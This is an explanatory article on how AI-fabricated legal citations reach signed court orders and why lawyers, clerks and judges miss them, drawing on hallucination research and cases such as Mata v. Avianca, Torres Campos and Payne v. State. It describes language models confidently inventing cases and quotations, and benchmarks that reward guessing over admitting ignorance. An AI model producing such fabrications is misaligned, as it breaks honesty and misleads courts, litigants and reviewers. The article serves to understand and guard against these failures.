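# When reviewers miss AI fabrications in courts and other institutions

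## What is an AI fabrication, and who is supposed to catch it?

An AI fabrication is text from a language model that refers to something that does not exist, or that credits a real source with something the source does not contain. Many people call it a hallucination. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text piece by piece from statistical patterns in an enormous body of writing. Lawyers, researchers, doctors and officials now draft with them, and some fabrications have ended up in signed court orders, published papers and government reports.

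Those documents had all passed through a review chain, a series of people who each handle a document and can stop an error before it becomes official. Review chains are easiest to see in American courts, because written rules set out many of the duties involved and judges tend to describe failures in public rulings.

### How a model comes to invent a source

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fabrication to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers fit the model to a vast collection of text, so that it gives high probability to strings that resemble real writing. A model can pick up facts that follow patterns, such as spelling, but other facts are arbitrary. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model whose training text contained the date once or never has little to go on beyond the format of a date. The researchers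 asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues base their mathematical argument on an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any model that generates text can also do this sorting by labeling as valid every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when sorting. Two correction terms loosen this bound, but both are small when false candidates far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Arbitrary facts follow no pattern that would help with sorting, so the model often missorts them and must also make errors when generating them. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should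 get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. A model that always answered "I don't know" would escape the bound, but it would fit the training text badly, and pretraining aims only to fit that text.

In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model to be useful and try to remove such errors. They measure progress with tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, so developers who tune models to these tests end up rewarding guessing.

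References fit this account well because their format is highly regular and common in the training text, while a minor court case may appear with its volume and page number only once or twice. A model can therefore produce a correctly formatted reference with the wrong content. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes the typical fabricated reference as correctly formatted, suited to its context and nearly impossible to tell from a real one without looking it up.

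How often this happens depends heavily on the model. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from medical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, and declined about half the requests. Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was right only about half the time, usually because the model added invented co-authors after a genuine first author. Models that can search a database may do better.

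*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT's default model on the same 92 legal drafting prompts. The share of case citations that were false fell from around 25% in the early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with twenty citations would contain at least one false one about three times in four at that last rate. These rates are lower bounds, because they count only cases that do not exist or whose name and number do not match. The newer models also cited more cases per document, many of them obscure ones that a reader is less likely to know.

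### What a legal citation contains

One of the best-known invented citations is Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). It begins with the names of the two parties. "F.3d" is the third series of the Federal Reporter, the printed volumes of federal appeal decisions. The decision should begin on page 1339 of volume 925. The brackets give the court, here the federal appeal court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the year. A lawyer normally adds a pincite (the exact page that supports the point), sometimes a quotation, and always a claim about what the case decided.

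Each part of the citation can be checked separately. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the ruling that dealt with this citation, Castel (2023) wrote that the reporter reference led to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court. The docket number on the supposed opinion belonged to yet another case, and the Eleventh Circuit's clerk had no record of any party called Varghese since electronic filing began there in 2010.

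Liu and colleagues at Princeton sort false citations into five kinds, drawing on real court filings. Their examples show that each kind takes more work to detect than the one before.

| Kind | Example | What a reader must do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A self-represented plaintiff (one without a lawyer) cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)"; no such case exists | Search for the name and number in a legal database |
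| Mismatched name | A lawyer cited Tinch v. Video Industrial Services under a database number that belongs to Dolberry v. Jakob | Open the document at that number and compare the names |
| Wrong page | The researchers altered a genuine pincite from page 514 to page 511 to make a test item | Find a copy with the official page numbers and read the page |
| Misquotation | A plaintiff attributed to Chambers v. NASCO a quotation that the decision does not contain | Search the full text for the exact words |
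| Misrepresented content | A lawyer cited Blackwell v. Eskin for a rule about identifying defamatory words; the opinion has nothing on it | Read the opinion and judge whether it supports the claim |

A cite check means opening every cited source to confirm that it exists, reads as quoted and supports the claim. Confirming only that a source exists misses misattributed citations, in which the source is real but does not contain the quotation or support the claim. In the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations in one side's opening brief were fabrications, yet most of the cases were real. A failed search also does not prove that a citation is fabricated. Liu and colleagues counted 132 genuine citations in their test material that returned nothing from CourtListener, a large free archive of American decisions. The subscription services Westlaw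 and LexisNexis hold many cases and page numbers that the free sites lack.

### The chain, from drafter to appeal court

The drafter may be a junior lawyer, a more experienced colleague or a litigant working alone with a chatbot. The drafter is best placed to check the citations, since whoever chose a case ought to have read it. Everyone who handles the document later tends to assume that the drafter did this check.

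The legal duty to check a court filing falls on whoever signs it. Federal Rule 11 requires a lawyer of record to sign each paper filed in court. By presenting it, the lawyer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious case for changing the law. A litigant without a lawyer gives the same certification. States have their own versions, such as Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*. A separate duty of candour, Rule 3.3 of New York's professional conduct rules, forbids a lawyer to make a false statement of law knowingly, or to leave one uncorrected. A lawyer who never checked a citation may not know that the case is false, but has still failed to make the inquiry that Rule 11 requires. The California Court of Appeal has warned that no paper filed in any court should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer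 has not personally read and verified. However, Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without considering what the signature means.

The next person who might catch a fabrication is opposing counsel, the lawyer for the other side. Rule 11 does not make this lawyer answerable for an opponent's citations. Courts rely instead on self-interest, since showing that the other side's authority is weak or false helps the lawyer's own client. In practice, opposing counsel reads the cases that threaten the client's position, at the client's expense, and assumes that a colleague bound by Rule 11 has at least cited sources that exist. When filers don't check their own citations, the checking falls to opposing counsel, clerks and judges, and Liu and colleagues list a series of rulings in which courts call those people badly placed to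 do it.

In a judge's office, known as chambers, law clerks do most of the checking. They are usually recent law graduates. Each judge decides what the clerks do, but Sheppard (2018), a law professor at Mercer University, lists verifying the citations in the parties' briefs among their common duties. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers* (2018) advises clerks to test the parties' positions and to look for authority that neither side cited. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* gives the fullest instructions. For an opinion that the court itself writes, clerks should confirm that each case supports the proposition attached to it and that the names, volume, page, court and year are right. Ideally, a second clerk should also check the last draft. Much less is expected of a bench memo, the short summary a judge uses at a hearing. It is often a page or two long and involves little independent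 research, so a clerk can write an acceptable one from the briefs alone.

A judge who signs a ruling takes responsibility for every word in it. *Unoriginal Sin* (Richmond, 2013) cites the Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which requires judges to work competently and diligently. This general duty does not explicitly require judges to look up each cited case themselves, and a judge with clerks and two opposing lawyers has some reason to think that others have done so.

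An appeal court is the last check, and it acts only if somebody appeals. It decides questions of law afresh, which ought to expose an invented case because the appeal judges have to consult the law themselves. But it defers to the trial judge's findings of fact, overturning them only for clear error, and to decisions within the trial judge's discretion. For example, when the California Court of Appeal reviewed a refusal to impose sanctions, it started from the presumption that the trial court's order was correct.

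### Proposed orders

Lawyers write much of what judges sign. A proposed order is a draft ruling that one side's lawyer writes for the judge's signature. The lawyer may submit it with the request for a ruling, or the judge may announce a decision in court and ask the winner to write it up. After a trial without a jury, the judge may ask one or both sides for proposed findings of fact and conclusions of law, which amount to a complete draft judgment. Carlton Fields' *The Adoption of Proposed Orders Verbatim* calls the practice ubiquitous and long-standing.

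Courts do this because of their workload. The notes to the Massachusetts rule on such findings, quoted by JR McCarthy Law (2022), justify the practice by "the volume and nature of the civil caseload". The winning lawyer already knows the file and can finish a draft in an afternoon, while a clerk might not get to it for weeks. A draft also sets out the exact relief, the deadlines and the standard wording. Above the Law's *More Courts Should Ask Litigants to Provide Proposed Orders* (2025) adds that judges routinely edit these drafts, which is why lawyers have to upload them as Word files.

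Chambers can edit a proposed order without checking its citations. The Federal Judicial Center advises the clerk to confirm that the losing side accepts the order's form, that any agreement between the parties is attached, and that the substance follows the judge's directions, but does not include reading the cited cases. For proposed findings and conclusions, the judge "may ask" a clerk to review the authorities in the trial briefs, so that review is optional. The losing lawyer's approval "as to form" confirms that the draft matches the ruling, and a lawyer can give it without reading a single case. According to Mitchell Williams' *Practice Pointer Orders Drafted by Opposing Counsel*, busy judges in Arkansas may sign a draft word for word in reliance on the winning lawyer's duty of candour, which can leave the person who wrote the draft responsible for checking it.

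Judges have long worried about adopting text that lawyers wrote, mostly because it could compromise their independence. In a 1964 case that Hall discusses in *Memorandum from Hall to Liebman*, the US Supreme Court quoted Judge Skelly Wright's advice to avoid "simply signing what some lawyer puts under your nose". The Court again criticised word-for-word adoption in Anderson v. Bessemer City (1985), which LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) reprints. But it treated findings adopted that way as the trial court's own, so they received the usual deference on appeal.

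Judges also copy from briefs, so lawyers' text can reach a ruling even when no one has submitted a proposed order. Richmond describes a Canadian trial judge who took 321 of the 368 paragraphs in a ruling almost verbatim from one side's submissions. Canada's Supreme Court held that the copying alone did not rebut the presumption that the judge had decided impartially.

### Mata v. Avianca

In the first widely known case of AI fabrication in a court, the chain of reviewers caught it. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit. His firm's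 research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of super search engine. He first asked it to argue the point, and the answer cited no cases. He then asked for "specific holdings" and "more cases", which ChatGPT generated.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. Castel found that LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had opened none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz after working with him for more than 25 years. LoDuca's review therefore added almost nothing to Schwartz's. Schwartz had at some point looked for the full Varghese decision and failed to find it. He recalled thinking about the missing cases, "Maybe it's unpublished" and "Maybe it was appealed."

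Avianca's lawyers caught the invented cases. The whole argument on a motion that could end the suit depended on those cases, so the defence had every reason to read them. On March 15, 2023, two weeks after the filing, they filed a five-page reply saying they had been "unable to locate most of the case law" and naming seven of the decisions. The court ran its own search, also failed to find several of them, and ordered copies. LoDuca sent in excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, including a Varghese opinion whose legal analysis Castel called "gibberish". Schwartz admitted on May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT, and in June Castel sanctioned both lawyers and their firm. He found bad faith less in the original filing than in their refusal to admit the problem after Avianca had pointed it out. By then the cases were notorious, but the lawyers hired to defend Schwartz and the firm still listed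 three of them in their own brief's table of authorities. They caught and corrected the mistake themselves.

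## How does an invented case end up in an order that a judge signs?

Avianca's lawyers reported the missing cases in *Mata* two weeks after the filing, before the judge had ruled on anything. In a San Diego dispute over a dog, about a year passed between the hearing and the first objection. By then a judicial officer had signed an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The California Court of Appeal traces both cases through the litigation in *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026). The lawyer who wrote them into the order represented the side they hurt.

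### A letter, a declaration and a reply

Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz ended their domestic partnership in July 2022. The judgment let each of them keep the property already in their possession and did not mention pets. Two years later Torres asked the family court for shared custody of their dog, Kyra, relying on a California statute that lets judges decide who owns and cares for a pet when a couple separates. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free.

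Bonar began with a letter to Torres's lawyer refusing the request. She cited Marriage of Twigg (1984) 34 Cal.3d 926, which supposedly made the emotional well-being and stability of the people involved crucial to custody decisions, and Marriage of Teegarden (1995) 33 Cal.App.4th 1572 for a similar point. Twigg does not exist, and the decision at page 926 of that volume is People v. Mozingo, a criminal case. Teegarden is a real case, but it dates from 1986, has a different citation and concerns financial support for a husband with lupus.

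Either lawyer could have discovered this in minutes by looking up one volume and page number. Bonar later said that she had no paid subscription to a legal research service at the time, but free archives such as CourtListener also allow searches by volume and page. The opinion does not explain why Torres's lawyer stayed silent. She may have seen no need to check the law in a letter between lawyers, since it was not a court filing.

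Bonar then filed an opposition to Torres's request and attached a declaration, a signed statement of facts, in which Munoz cited Twigg and added that the precedent applied to pets. Declarations normally contain what a witness knows first-hand, so a legal citation is out of place in one, and it was easy for everyone to treat it as someone else's responsibility. Munoz was not a lawyer and believed the case was real. Bonar's name was on the form the declaration was attached to, but when the Court of Appeal later asked about Twigg, she named her client's declaration as one of its two sources.

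Torres replied with a declaration that disputed Munoz's account but did not challenge the Twigg citation. The format may have contributed here too, since a reply declaration responds to factual claims with other factual claims. Still, his lawyer had now received the citation twice, and Torres stood to gain if it was discredited.

### The losing side writes the order

The hearing took place on September 19, 2024, before a court commissioner whom both sides had accepted as a temporary judge. Torres and Munoz testified, and no court reporter took a transcript. The commissioner granted no visits and told Torres's lawyer to write up the ruling.

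So Torres's lawyer had to draft a decision against her own client. In her draft, the court "notes" that Twigg and Teegarden require it to weigh the parties' well-being and stability, then denies Torres custody because further contact would be bad for their mental stability. The draft also found, without citing a case, that Torres had no substantial relationship with Kyra because he had not visited in the past year.

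It is unclear how Teegarden got into this draft. The Court of Appeal describes Munoz's declaration as citing only Twigg, while the letter to Torres's lawyer cited both cases. Someone may have mentioned Teegarden at the hearing, or the lawyer may have taken it from the letter. Bonar could not recall whether anyone had argued either case, and there is no transcript to check.

This was probably the best chance anyone had to stop the error. The lawyer was typing the two citations into an order for a judge to sign, her client would benefit if they were false, and California courts require whoever submits a paper to have read every case in it. But she had been given the secretarial task of recording what the commissioner had decided, and a person doing that doesn't naturally ask whether the decision's legal basis exists. Also, if the commissioner had relied on Twigg aloud, a draft that left it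 out would have been inaccurate. If she had looked up the case, she would have failed to find it and could have told the court before submitting anything. The Court of Appeal was confident that a timely objection would have prevented the error.

The commissioner approved the draft as conforming to the oral ruling, which an order can do even if the cases it cites don't exist. Catching the error would have meant looking up two citations. The opinion does not explain why the commissioner didn't look them up, but it may have been reassuring that the draft came from Torres's side. Munoz's side had cited Twigg, and Torres's side then included it in the draft as law, against its own interest. To anyone who assumed the lawyers had read the cases they cited, both sides must have seemed to agree that Twigg existed.

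### Bonar defends the cases

Torres appealed but filed no opening brief, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in August 2025. He asked the court to reinstate it, describing the legal issue as novel. Bonar cited Twigg and Teegarden to argue that it was not. The court denied Torres's request. Nothing in its later opinion suggests that any judge or staff member looked up the two cases at that point, so the appeal court seems to have missed the fabrications too. The motion mainly concerned a missed brief, which may be why nobody checked the case law closely.

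Torres tried again with a second motion, in which he told the court for the first time that both authorities were "invented case law". His own side was therefore the first to notice, long after it had submitted the order. The record does not show what prompted the discovery. The opinion names David Beavans as Torres's lawyer on appeal and refers to the lawyer who drafted the order as "her", so a lawyer reading the order for the first time may have noticed the fabrications.

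Bonar answered that the accusation was "entirely unfounded" and a product of opposing counsel's "incompetence". She then supplied new details about Twigg, all of them fictitious: a decision date of July 5, 1984, citations to it in two other series of law reports, and a description of how the California Supreme Court had reversed a lower court for giving too little weight to mental health. For Teegarden, she gave the correct 1986 citation, blamed the earlier one on a typing mistake, and described the husband's lupus and his claim for support. Evidently she, or some tool she was using, could find a real case when one existed. She also relied on the signed order, arguing that her opponent's failure to find Twigg did not undo the trial court's reliance on "this established precedent".

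The Court of Appeal reinstated the appeal and ordered Bonar to produce a copy of Twigg from an official reporter. She admitted only then that the case did not exist. She said she had assumed "the citations had already been vetted and could be relied upon as accurate" because the material was in the Superior Court's official record. In a later response, she added that she thought she "had to defend the trial court's order as written". Her own side had brought Twigg into the case. Torres's lawyer copied it, the commissioner signed the copy, and Bonar then took the signature as evidence that somebody had checked.

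Munoz traced Twigg to a Reddit article that a paralegal friend had sent her about pet custody battles. Its author, a blogger and animal rescuer writing as Sassafras Patterdale, called Twigg a "watershed" decision. Bonar recalled someone reading the article to the family over dinner. Nobody established where the blogger had found the case.

AI's role is only partly established. The court described Teegarden as "apparently generated by AI". The extra details about Twigg appeared in neither the Reddit article nor the order, and Bonar said at oral argument that she could not remember their source. She had been using online tools that included AI, and she conceded that the false information may have come from them. But a person may have made up Twigg itself. The distinction made little difference to the review chain, since nobody who handled the citation before the judge signed the order would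 have treated a human invention differently.

The court fined Bonar $5,000 and reported her to the State Bar. Recent sanctions for fabricated authority had included $1,500 and $1,750, but the court judged her conduct worse because she persisted after a warning and never fully explained the added details.

### Torres is right and still loses

Torres won on the main legal point. A family court has discretion over pets, but a judge must exercise that discretion under real legal principles. The California Court of Appeal had "no difficulty" in holding that material reliance on fictional cases is an abuse of discretion. The judges did not say that the outcome was wrong, and the commissioner might have reached the same result by applying real law.

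They still affirmed the order because of forfeiture, the rule that a party who fails to object to an error in time loses the right to complain of it. Torres's lawyer had written and submitted the text Torres was now attacking, and she had never told the commissioner that anything was wrong with it. The rule is meant to make parties raise errors while the trial court can still fix them, and to keep them from saving an objection in case they lose. The appellate court could have overlooked the forfeiture but declined, because that would have excused the lawyer's failure to verify her own draft.

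The ruling is defensible because, without it, a lawyer could submit an unchecked order, lose, and then use the carelessness to reopen the case. But the result is uncomfortable. Nothing in the opinion suggests that Torres's lawyer knew about the problem and held it back, so the worry about tactics hardly applies to her. Torres bore the consequences, and an order that the appeal court itself considers legally defective stays in force. The judges called the circumstances "highly unusual", which should limit the ruling's reach. They also suggested in a footnote that California's rule-makers consider requirements for verifying citations, particularly in orders that the parties draft.

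### Shahid v. Esaam: the fake cases undo the order

In the Georgia cases, the winning side wrote the order. Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, a substitute for delivering the papers to her in person. The court granted the divorce that July. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court in October 2023 to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not made a proper effort to find her.

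Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, cited seven cases in response. None of them appears to exist, according to the later Georgia Court of Appeals decision in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025). A reader who looked up one would have had good reason to look up the rest. Instead, two of the seven went into the order denying Shahid's request, and the order lists Lynch as the person who prepared it.

Shahid's side was the first on record to notice that both cases in the order were fictitious. She pointed this out in her application to appeal and again in her brief, but Lynch did not respond to the point. Of the 15 cases cited in Lynch's own brief, seven did not exist and four were real but had nothing to do with the claims attached to them. She used one of the non-existent cases to support a request for her client's legal fees. Watkins imposed a penalty of $2,500, the most the law allowed. The appeal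 court made no finding on "who (or what)" had put the false cases into the order, because it does not hear evidence, and it could only speculate that AI had written Lynch's brief.

Like Torres, Shahid had no transcript of the hearing, and without one a Georgia appeal court will normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the two false citations were enough to rebut the presumption, because they were visible on the face of the order and left the appeal court with no real reasoning to review. The court vacated, or cancelled, the order and required a new hearing. The California judges cited *Shahid* with approval about eight months later, when they explained how fake cases obstruct an appeal. Shahid, however, had not written the order she was challenging.

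### Payne v. State: the appeal court finds the errors itself

Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence for killing Kenneth Herring, a driver she had chased after a collision in 2019. She asked for a new trial, arguing that her trial lawyer should have raised other defences, including Georgia's old law on citizen's arrest. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, used AI to draft the briefs opposing that request and then the proposed order denying it. Leslie, who had 22 years in practice and no disciplinary record, did not verify the AI's citations. Judge Jewel Scott signed the order on September 12, 2025.

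Payne's lawyer on appeal, Andrew Fleischman, missed the false citations, though he had good reason to examine an order that kept his client in prison. He apologised to the justices and told them, "I sometimes don't read all the cases cited in my opponent's brief" (quoted in Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'*).

The Georgia Supreme Court was the first to notice the false citations. At the hearing on March 18, 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson let both sides finish their arguments and then told Leslie that the order contained at least five citations to cases that don't exist. At least five more did not support the claims attached to them, and three of the quotations were not real. Leslie replied that she had prepared an order but that it "was revised". Her superior, District Attorney Tasha Mosley, denied this to the local station WSB-TV. Law&Crime compared the documents and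 found that the proposed order had 37 pages and the signed one 33, with the same number of citations in each. It therefore does not look as if the order was shortened by someone checking the cases.

Peterson had addressed this danger a month earlier, in a speech on the state of Georgia's courts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) quoted him as saying that the harm from false citations was "relatively minimal so long as judges read the cases that are cited to them". He was surely right that the harm depends on whether judges read the cases, but nobody seems to have looked up the ones cited in Payne's case until the file reached his own court.

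Leslie missed one bad citation and misdescribed another even in a compulsory recheck. The Georgia Supreme Court's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026) recounts that the justices gave her a list of nine bad citations in the trial court's order and demanded an explanation. She knew there were errors to find, and her right to appear before the court was at stake. She identified twelve more bad citations in her trial briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her brief on appeal. When the justices went through the filings again, they found that one of her twelve, Bryant v. State, appears not to exist, though she had reported only that it failed to support its point. They also found that she had not listed Hamm v. State, a real case that did not support the claim. Both were also in the signed order, bringing its total to at least eleven bad citations.

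On May 5, 2026, the court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of legal education before she could return. It also admonished her office, though two justices objected to that. It vacated the order and told the trial court to write a new one, which "shall not be prepared by counsel for either party". The justices did not rule on Payne's arguments. Fleischman complained to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the prosecution had made the mistake and "my client is going to spend more time in prison because of it."

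### Henry County Schools v. Grant: one error among many

On June 10, 2026, five weeks after *Payne*, the Georgia Court of Appeals overturned another order of this kind. Three Black former principals had sued a school district for race discrimination. The district claimed immunity, and the trial court signed an order that the principals' lawyer had drafted. The appeals court held the district immune from some of the claims (Elletson, 2026, *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court*).

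The order contained at least one hallucinated case. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, quotes the appeal court's list of other errors. The draft applied federal law on motions to dismiss, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination, misquoted cases and ignored Georgia precedent that bound the trial court. The appeal judges found it "troubling" that a lawyer had submitted such a draft and "regrettable" that the trial court had caught none of the errors. In the quoted passage, they do not say whether they or the school district first spotted the invented case.

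Checking that every citation existed would have removed the hallucinated case but left most of this order's defects in place. Someone in chambers would have had to research the question independently to find the missing Georgia precedent, and that takes much more work than a cite check.

### What the signature added

In all four cases a lawyer wrote the false citations into the draft order, and there is no sign that the judge or the judge's staff opened the cited cases before signing. The judges signed the drafts whether the lawyer had a motive to expose the citations, as Torres's lawyer did, or to keep them, as the three Georgia lawyers did.

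An invented case can end up in a signed order partly because the people who handle the draft are mostly checking for things other than whether the cited cases are real. The drafter checks that it matches the ruling. The other side, if it looks at all, checks whether it claims more than the judge decided. The judge checks that it gives the intended result. They can all do this conscientiously without opening a single case, and each can assume that someone else has done so, which makes it more likely that when one person misses the fabrication, the next will too.

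We can't tell from these four orders how often a judge's review succeeds, because when a judge removes a false citation before signing, there is no defective order to appeal. They do show what happens when a judge signs without that review. Before the order in *Torres Campos* was signed, an email to the court would have been enough to correct it. Afterwards, the challenge involved an appeal, a dismissal, two motions to reinstate and a published opinion almost eighteen months after the hearing, and the order survived. Payne waited nearly eight months for a decision that sent her back to the trial court.

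The signature also changed how other people treated the citations. Twigg had started as something a blogger wrote on Reddit. Once it was in a signed order, a lawyer felt bound to defend it, and she cited the trial court's reliance on it as a reason to believe the case was real. An appeal court also presumes that a signed order is correct unless the losing side proves otherwise, whether or not anyone in chambers has read the cases it cites.

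## Why does opposing counsel miss it, or fail to be heard?

Judges count on each side to point out errors in the other's brief. In May 2026, while preparing to hear an appeal about a fall on a New York sidewalk, Justice Hector LaSalle noticed that the plaintiff's brief relied on law that did not exist. He told the lawyers that when he turned to the other side's papers, "I expected to see something". The two defendants had separate lawyers who each filed a brief, and neither brief mentioned the problem.

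404 Media's *Watch These Judges Rip Into Lawyers For Citing Cases That Don't Exist* recounts a hearing at which judges asked two lawyers why they hadn't objected to an opponent's brief. The brief cited three cases that appeared to be fictitious and seemed to misrepresent the law in ten more places. It was filed for Judith Landberg, who had tripped on raised bricks and sued the city and the owner of the adjoining property. Ross Friscia, who represented the owner, said he hadn't noticed that the brief had a legal principle wrong, and promised that in future he would check even cases cited for "general principles of law". Elizabeth Freedman, who represented the city, said she had read all the briefs but concentrated on the part that concerned her client, and that the rest "was not our issue".

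Those are poor answers to give a judge, but they describe how a lawyer with one client and a limited budget reads a brief. Both clients had won in the trial court, and both won on appeal two weeks later.

### Winning without opening the cases

In *Noland*, the case in which a brief contained 21 fabricated quotations, the defendants answered the brief's arguments and won. Sylvia Noland's lead argument was that a trial judge had no power to consider a second request for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) on the same grounds as the first. California's Supreme Court had rejected that argument in 2005. A lawyer who knew of that decision could defeat the argument without reading anything Noland cited for it.

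Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, had written drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, run the results through other AI programs to look for errors, and filed them without reading them. The California Court of Appeal fined him $10,000, payable to the court. The defendants asked for all their legal fees for the appeal, but the judges awarded none because the defendants had not alerted the court to the fabrications and had not submitted evidence of their fees. The defendants had apparently learned of the fabrications only when the court demanded an explanation from Mostafavi.

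The oversight cost the defendants the fees, and a motion pointing out the fabrications might also have spared them much of the work of arguing the merits. The judges wrote that the fabrications would have justified striking the brief or dismissing the appeal. They ruled on the arguments instead, partly because nothing suggested that Noland knew what her lawyer had done and partly because the defendants had already answered her on the merits.

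Fabrications can also appear in passages that nobody disputes. In *Dec v. Mullin* (Brennan, 2026), a Polish citizen challenged the government's refusal of an immigration waiver. Her lawyer's brief cited two non-existent cases and included an invented quotation, mainly to support the standard of review (how closely an appeal court examines the decision below). Both sides agreed on that standard, so the government had little to gain by checking the citations. Chief Judge Brennan still wrote that opposing counsel's failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". Dec's lawyer denied using AI and said she had presumably copied the passage from another brief several months earlier. If she was right, opposing counsel in an earlier case may have missed the same citations.

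Opposing counsel may see little reason to check citations for a point both sides accept, but that excuse is weaker when the errors run through the whole brief. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, which the same appeals court decided two months later, about half the cases in the petitioner's brief either did not exist or were wrongly labeled as Seventh Circuit decisions. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the judges asked the government's lawyer at the hearing whether the government should have noticed, and indicated that its brief would have been stronger if it had.

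In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025), a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas made the same complaint about a much shorter list of citations. A fired employee's lawyer had responded to the city's motion to dismiss with four badly wrong citations, and had also misstated what the cases held. His law clerk had produced the citations with AI. The only accurate citation in the response was one the city had used in its own motion. The judge found the problems and fined the lawyer $2,500. The city could have flagged them in a reply or a supplemental filing. She did not consider its oversight sanctionable, but she said she expected all parties to report such errors, since "otherwise, the risk is too great that such errors will persist undetected". That expectation is fair, but a reply is usually optional, and a defendant who thinks the response is weak has a good reason to save the expense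 of writing one.

### Who pays for the search

A chatbot produces a citation in seconds. An earlier ruling quoted in *Elizondo* describes the result as legal fiction that "takes inordinately longer to respond to than to create". The opponent's client pays for the time spent responding. Most of the bad citations in Landberg's brief were to real cases whose content the brief misrepresented, which takes longer to expose than an invented case.

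Finding a fabrication does not always end the expense either. A man without a lawyer sued Amazon and cited a non-existent case in his complaint. After Amazon alerted the court, he filed a motion citing six more. The law firm Ropes & Gray includes the April 2025 decision in its table of AI rulings.

Amazon can afford this, but a self-represented litigant facing a lawyer's invented citations usually has no subscription to Westlaw or LexisNexis, and a failed search on a free site proves little. *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys' Faulty Reliance* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the New York judges fined Landberg's lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500. A few weeks earlier they had fined a self-represented father $250 for one non-existent case, and they justified the difference partly by the lawyer's access to Westlaw.

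Some self-represented people still catch fabrications. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a man challenging a change to his military health plan's drug coverage told the court that a federal prosecutor's brief contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented what cases had decided. The court checked and found he was right. One of the cases was a published federal appeal decision, which anyone can read online for free. An obscure trial ruling available only from a paid service would have been harder for him to check.

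### Four lawyers in Mississippi

Tom Withers, a lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over fees he said it owed him. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who prepared filings and a Mississippi lawyer who acted as local counsel. In November 2025, Judge Sharion Aycock's court reviewed the briefs and could not find some of the authorities, because both sides had cited cases that did not exist.

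Kathleen Wilson, who represented Withers, had drafted with an AI tool and testified that she didn't know it could invent sources. Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, had used her firm's AI research software, although lawyers were supposed to verify its output under the firm's policy. Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case* (2026) reports that Aycock found Williams knew the software was not designed for Mississippi law. The local lawyers, Shauncey Ridgeway and Mark McClinton, said they did not use AI in their own work. Ridgeway signed without checking the sources, and McClinton let Williams sign for him.

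Each brief therefore had an author, a local lawyer who was supposed to read it, and two opposing lawyers who had to answer it, but it was the court that caught the false citations. Lawyers who don't open the cases cited in their own briefs seem unlikely to open those cited in their opponents'. If they also use AI to summarise the other side's filings, an invented case may never reach a person who would think to look it up.

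On June 8, 2026, Aycock disqualified all four lawyers. She fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each, barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years, and called the case a prime example of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. She also cancelled the trial. 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial* quotes Rob Freund, a lawyer who tracks such cases, as saying the two clients were in effect "paying for ChatGPT (or whatever LLM) to argue against itself". Aycock did not accuse either client of wrongdoing, but both had to find new lawyers.

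### H. C. v. Contreras: the judge had the warning

In the examples so far, opposing counsel didn't check for fabrications. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), opposing counsel found an invented case and reported it before the judge ruled, but the judge still relied on it.

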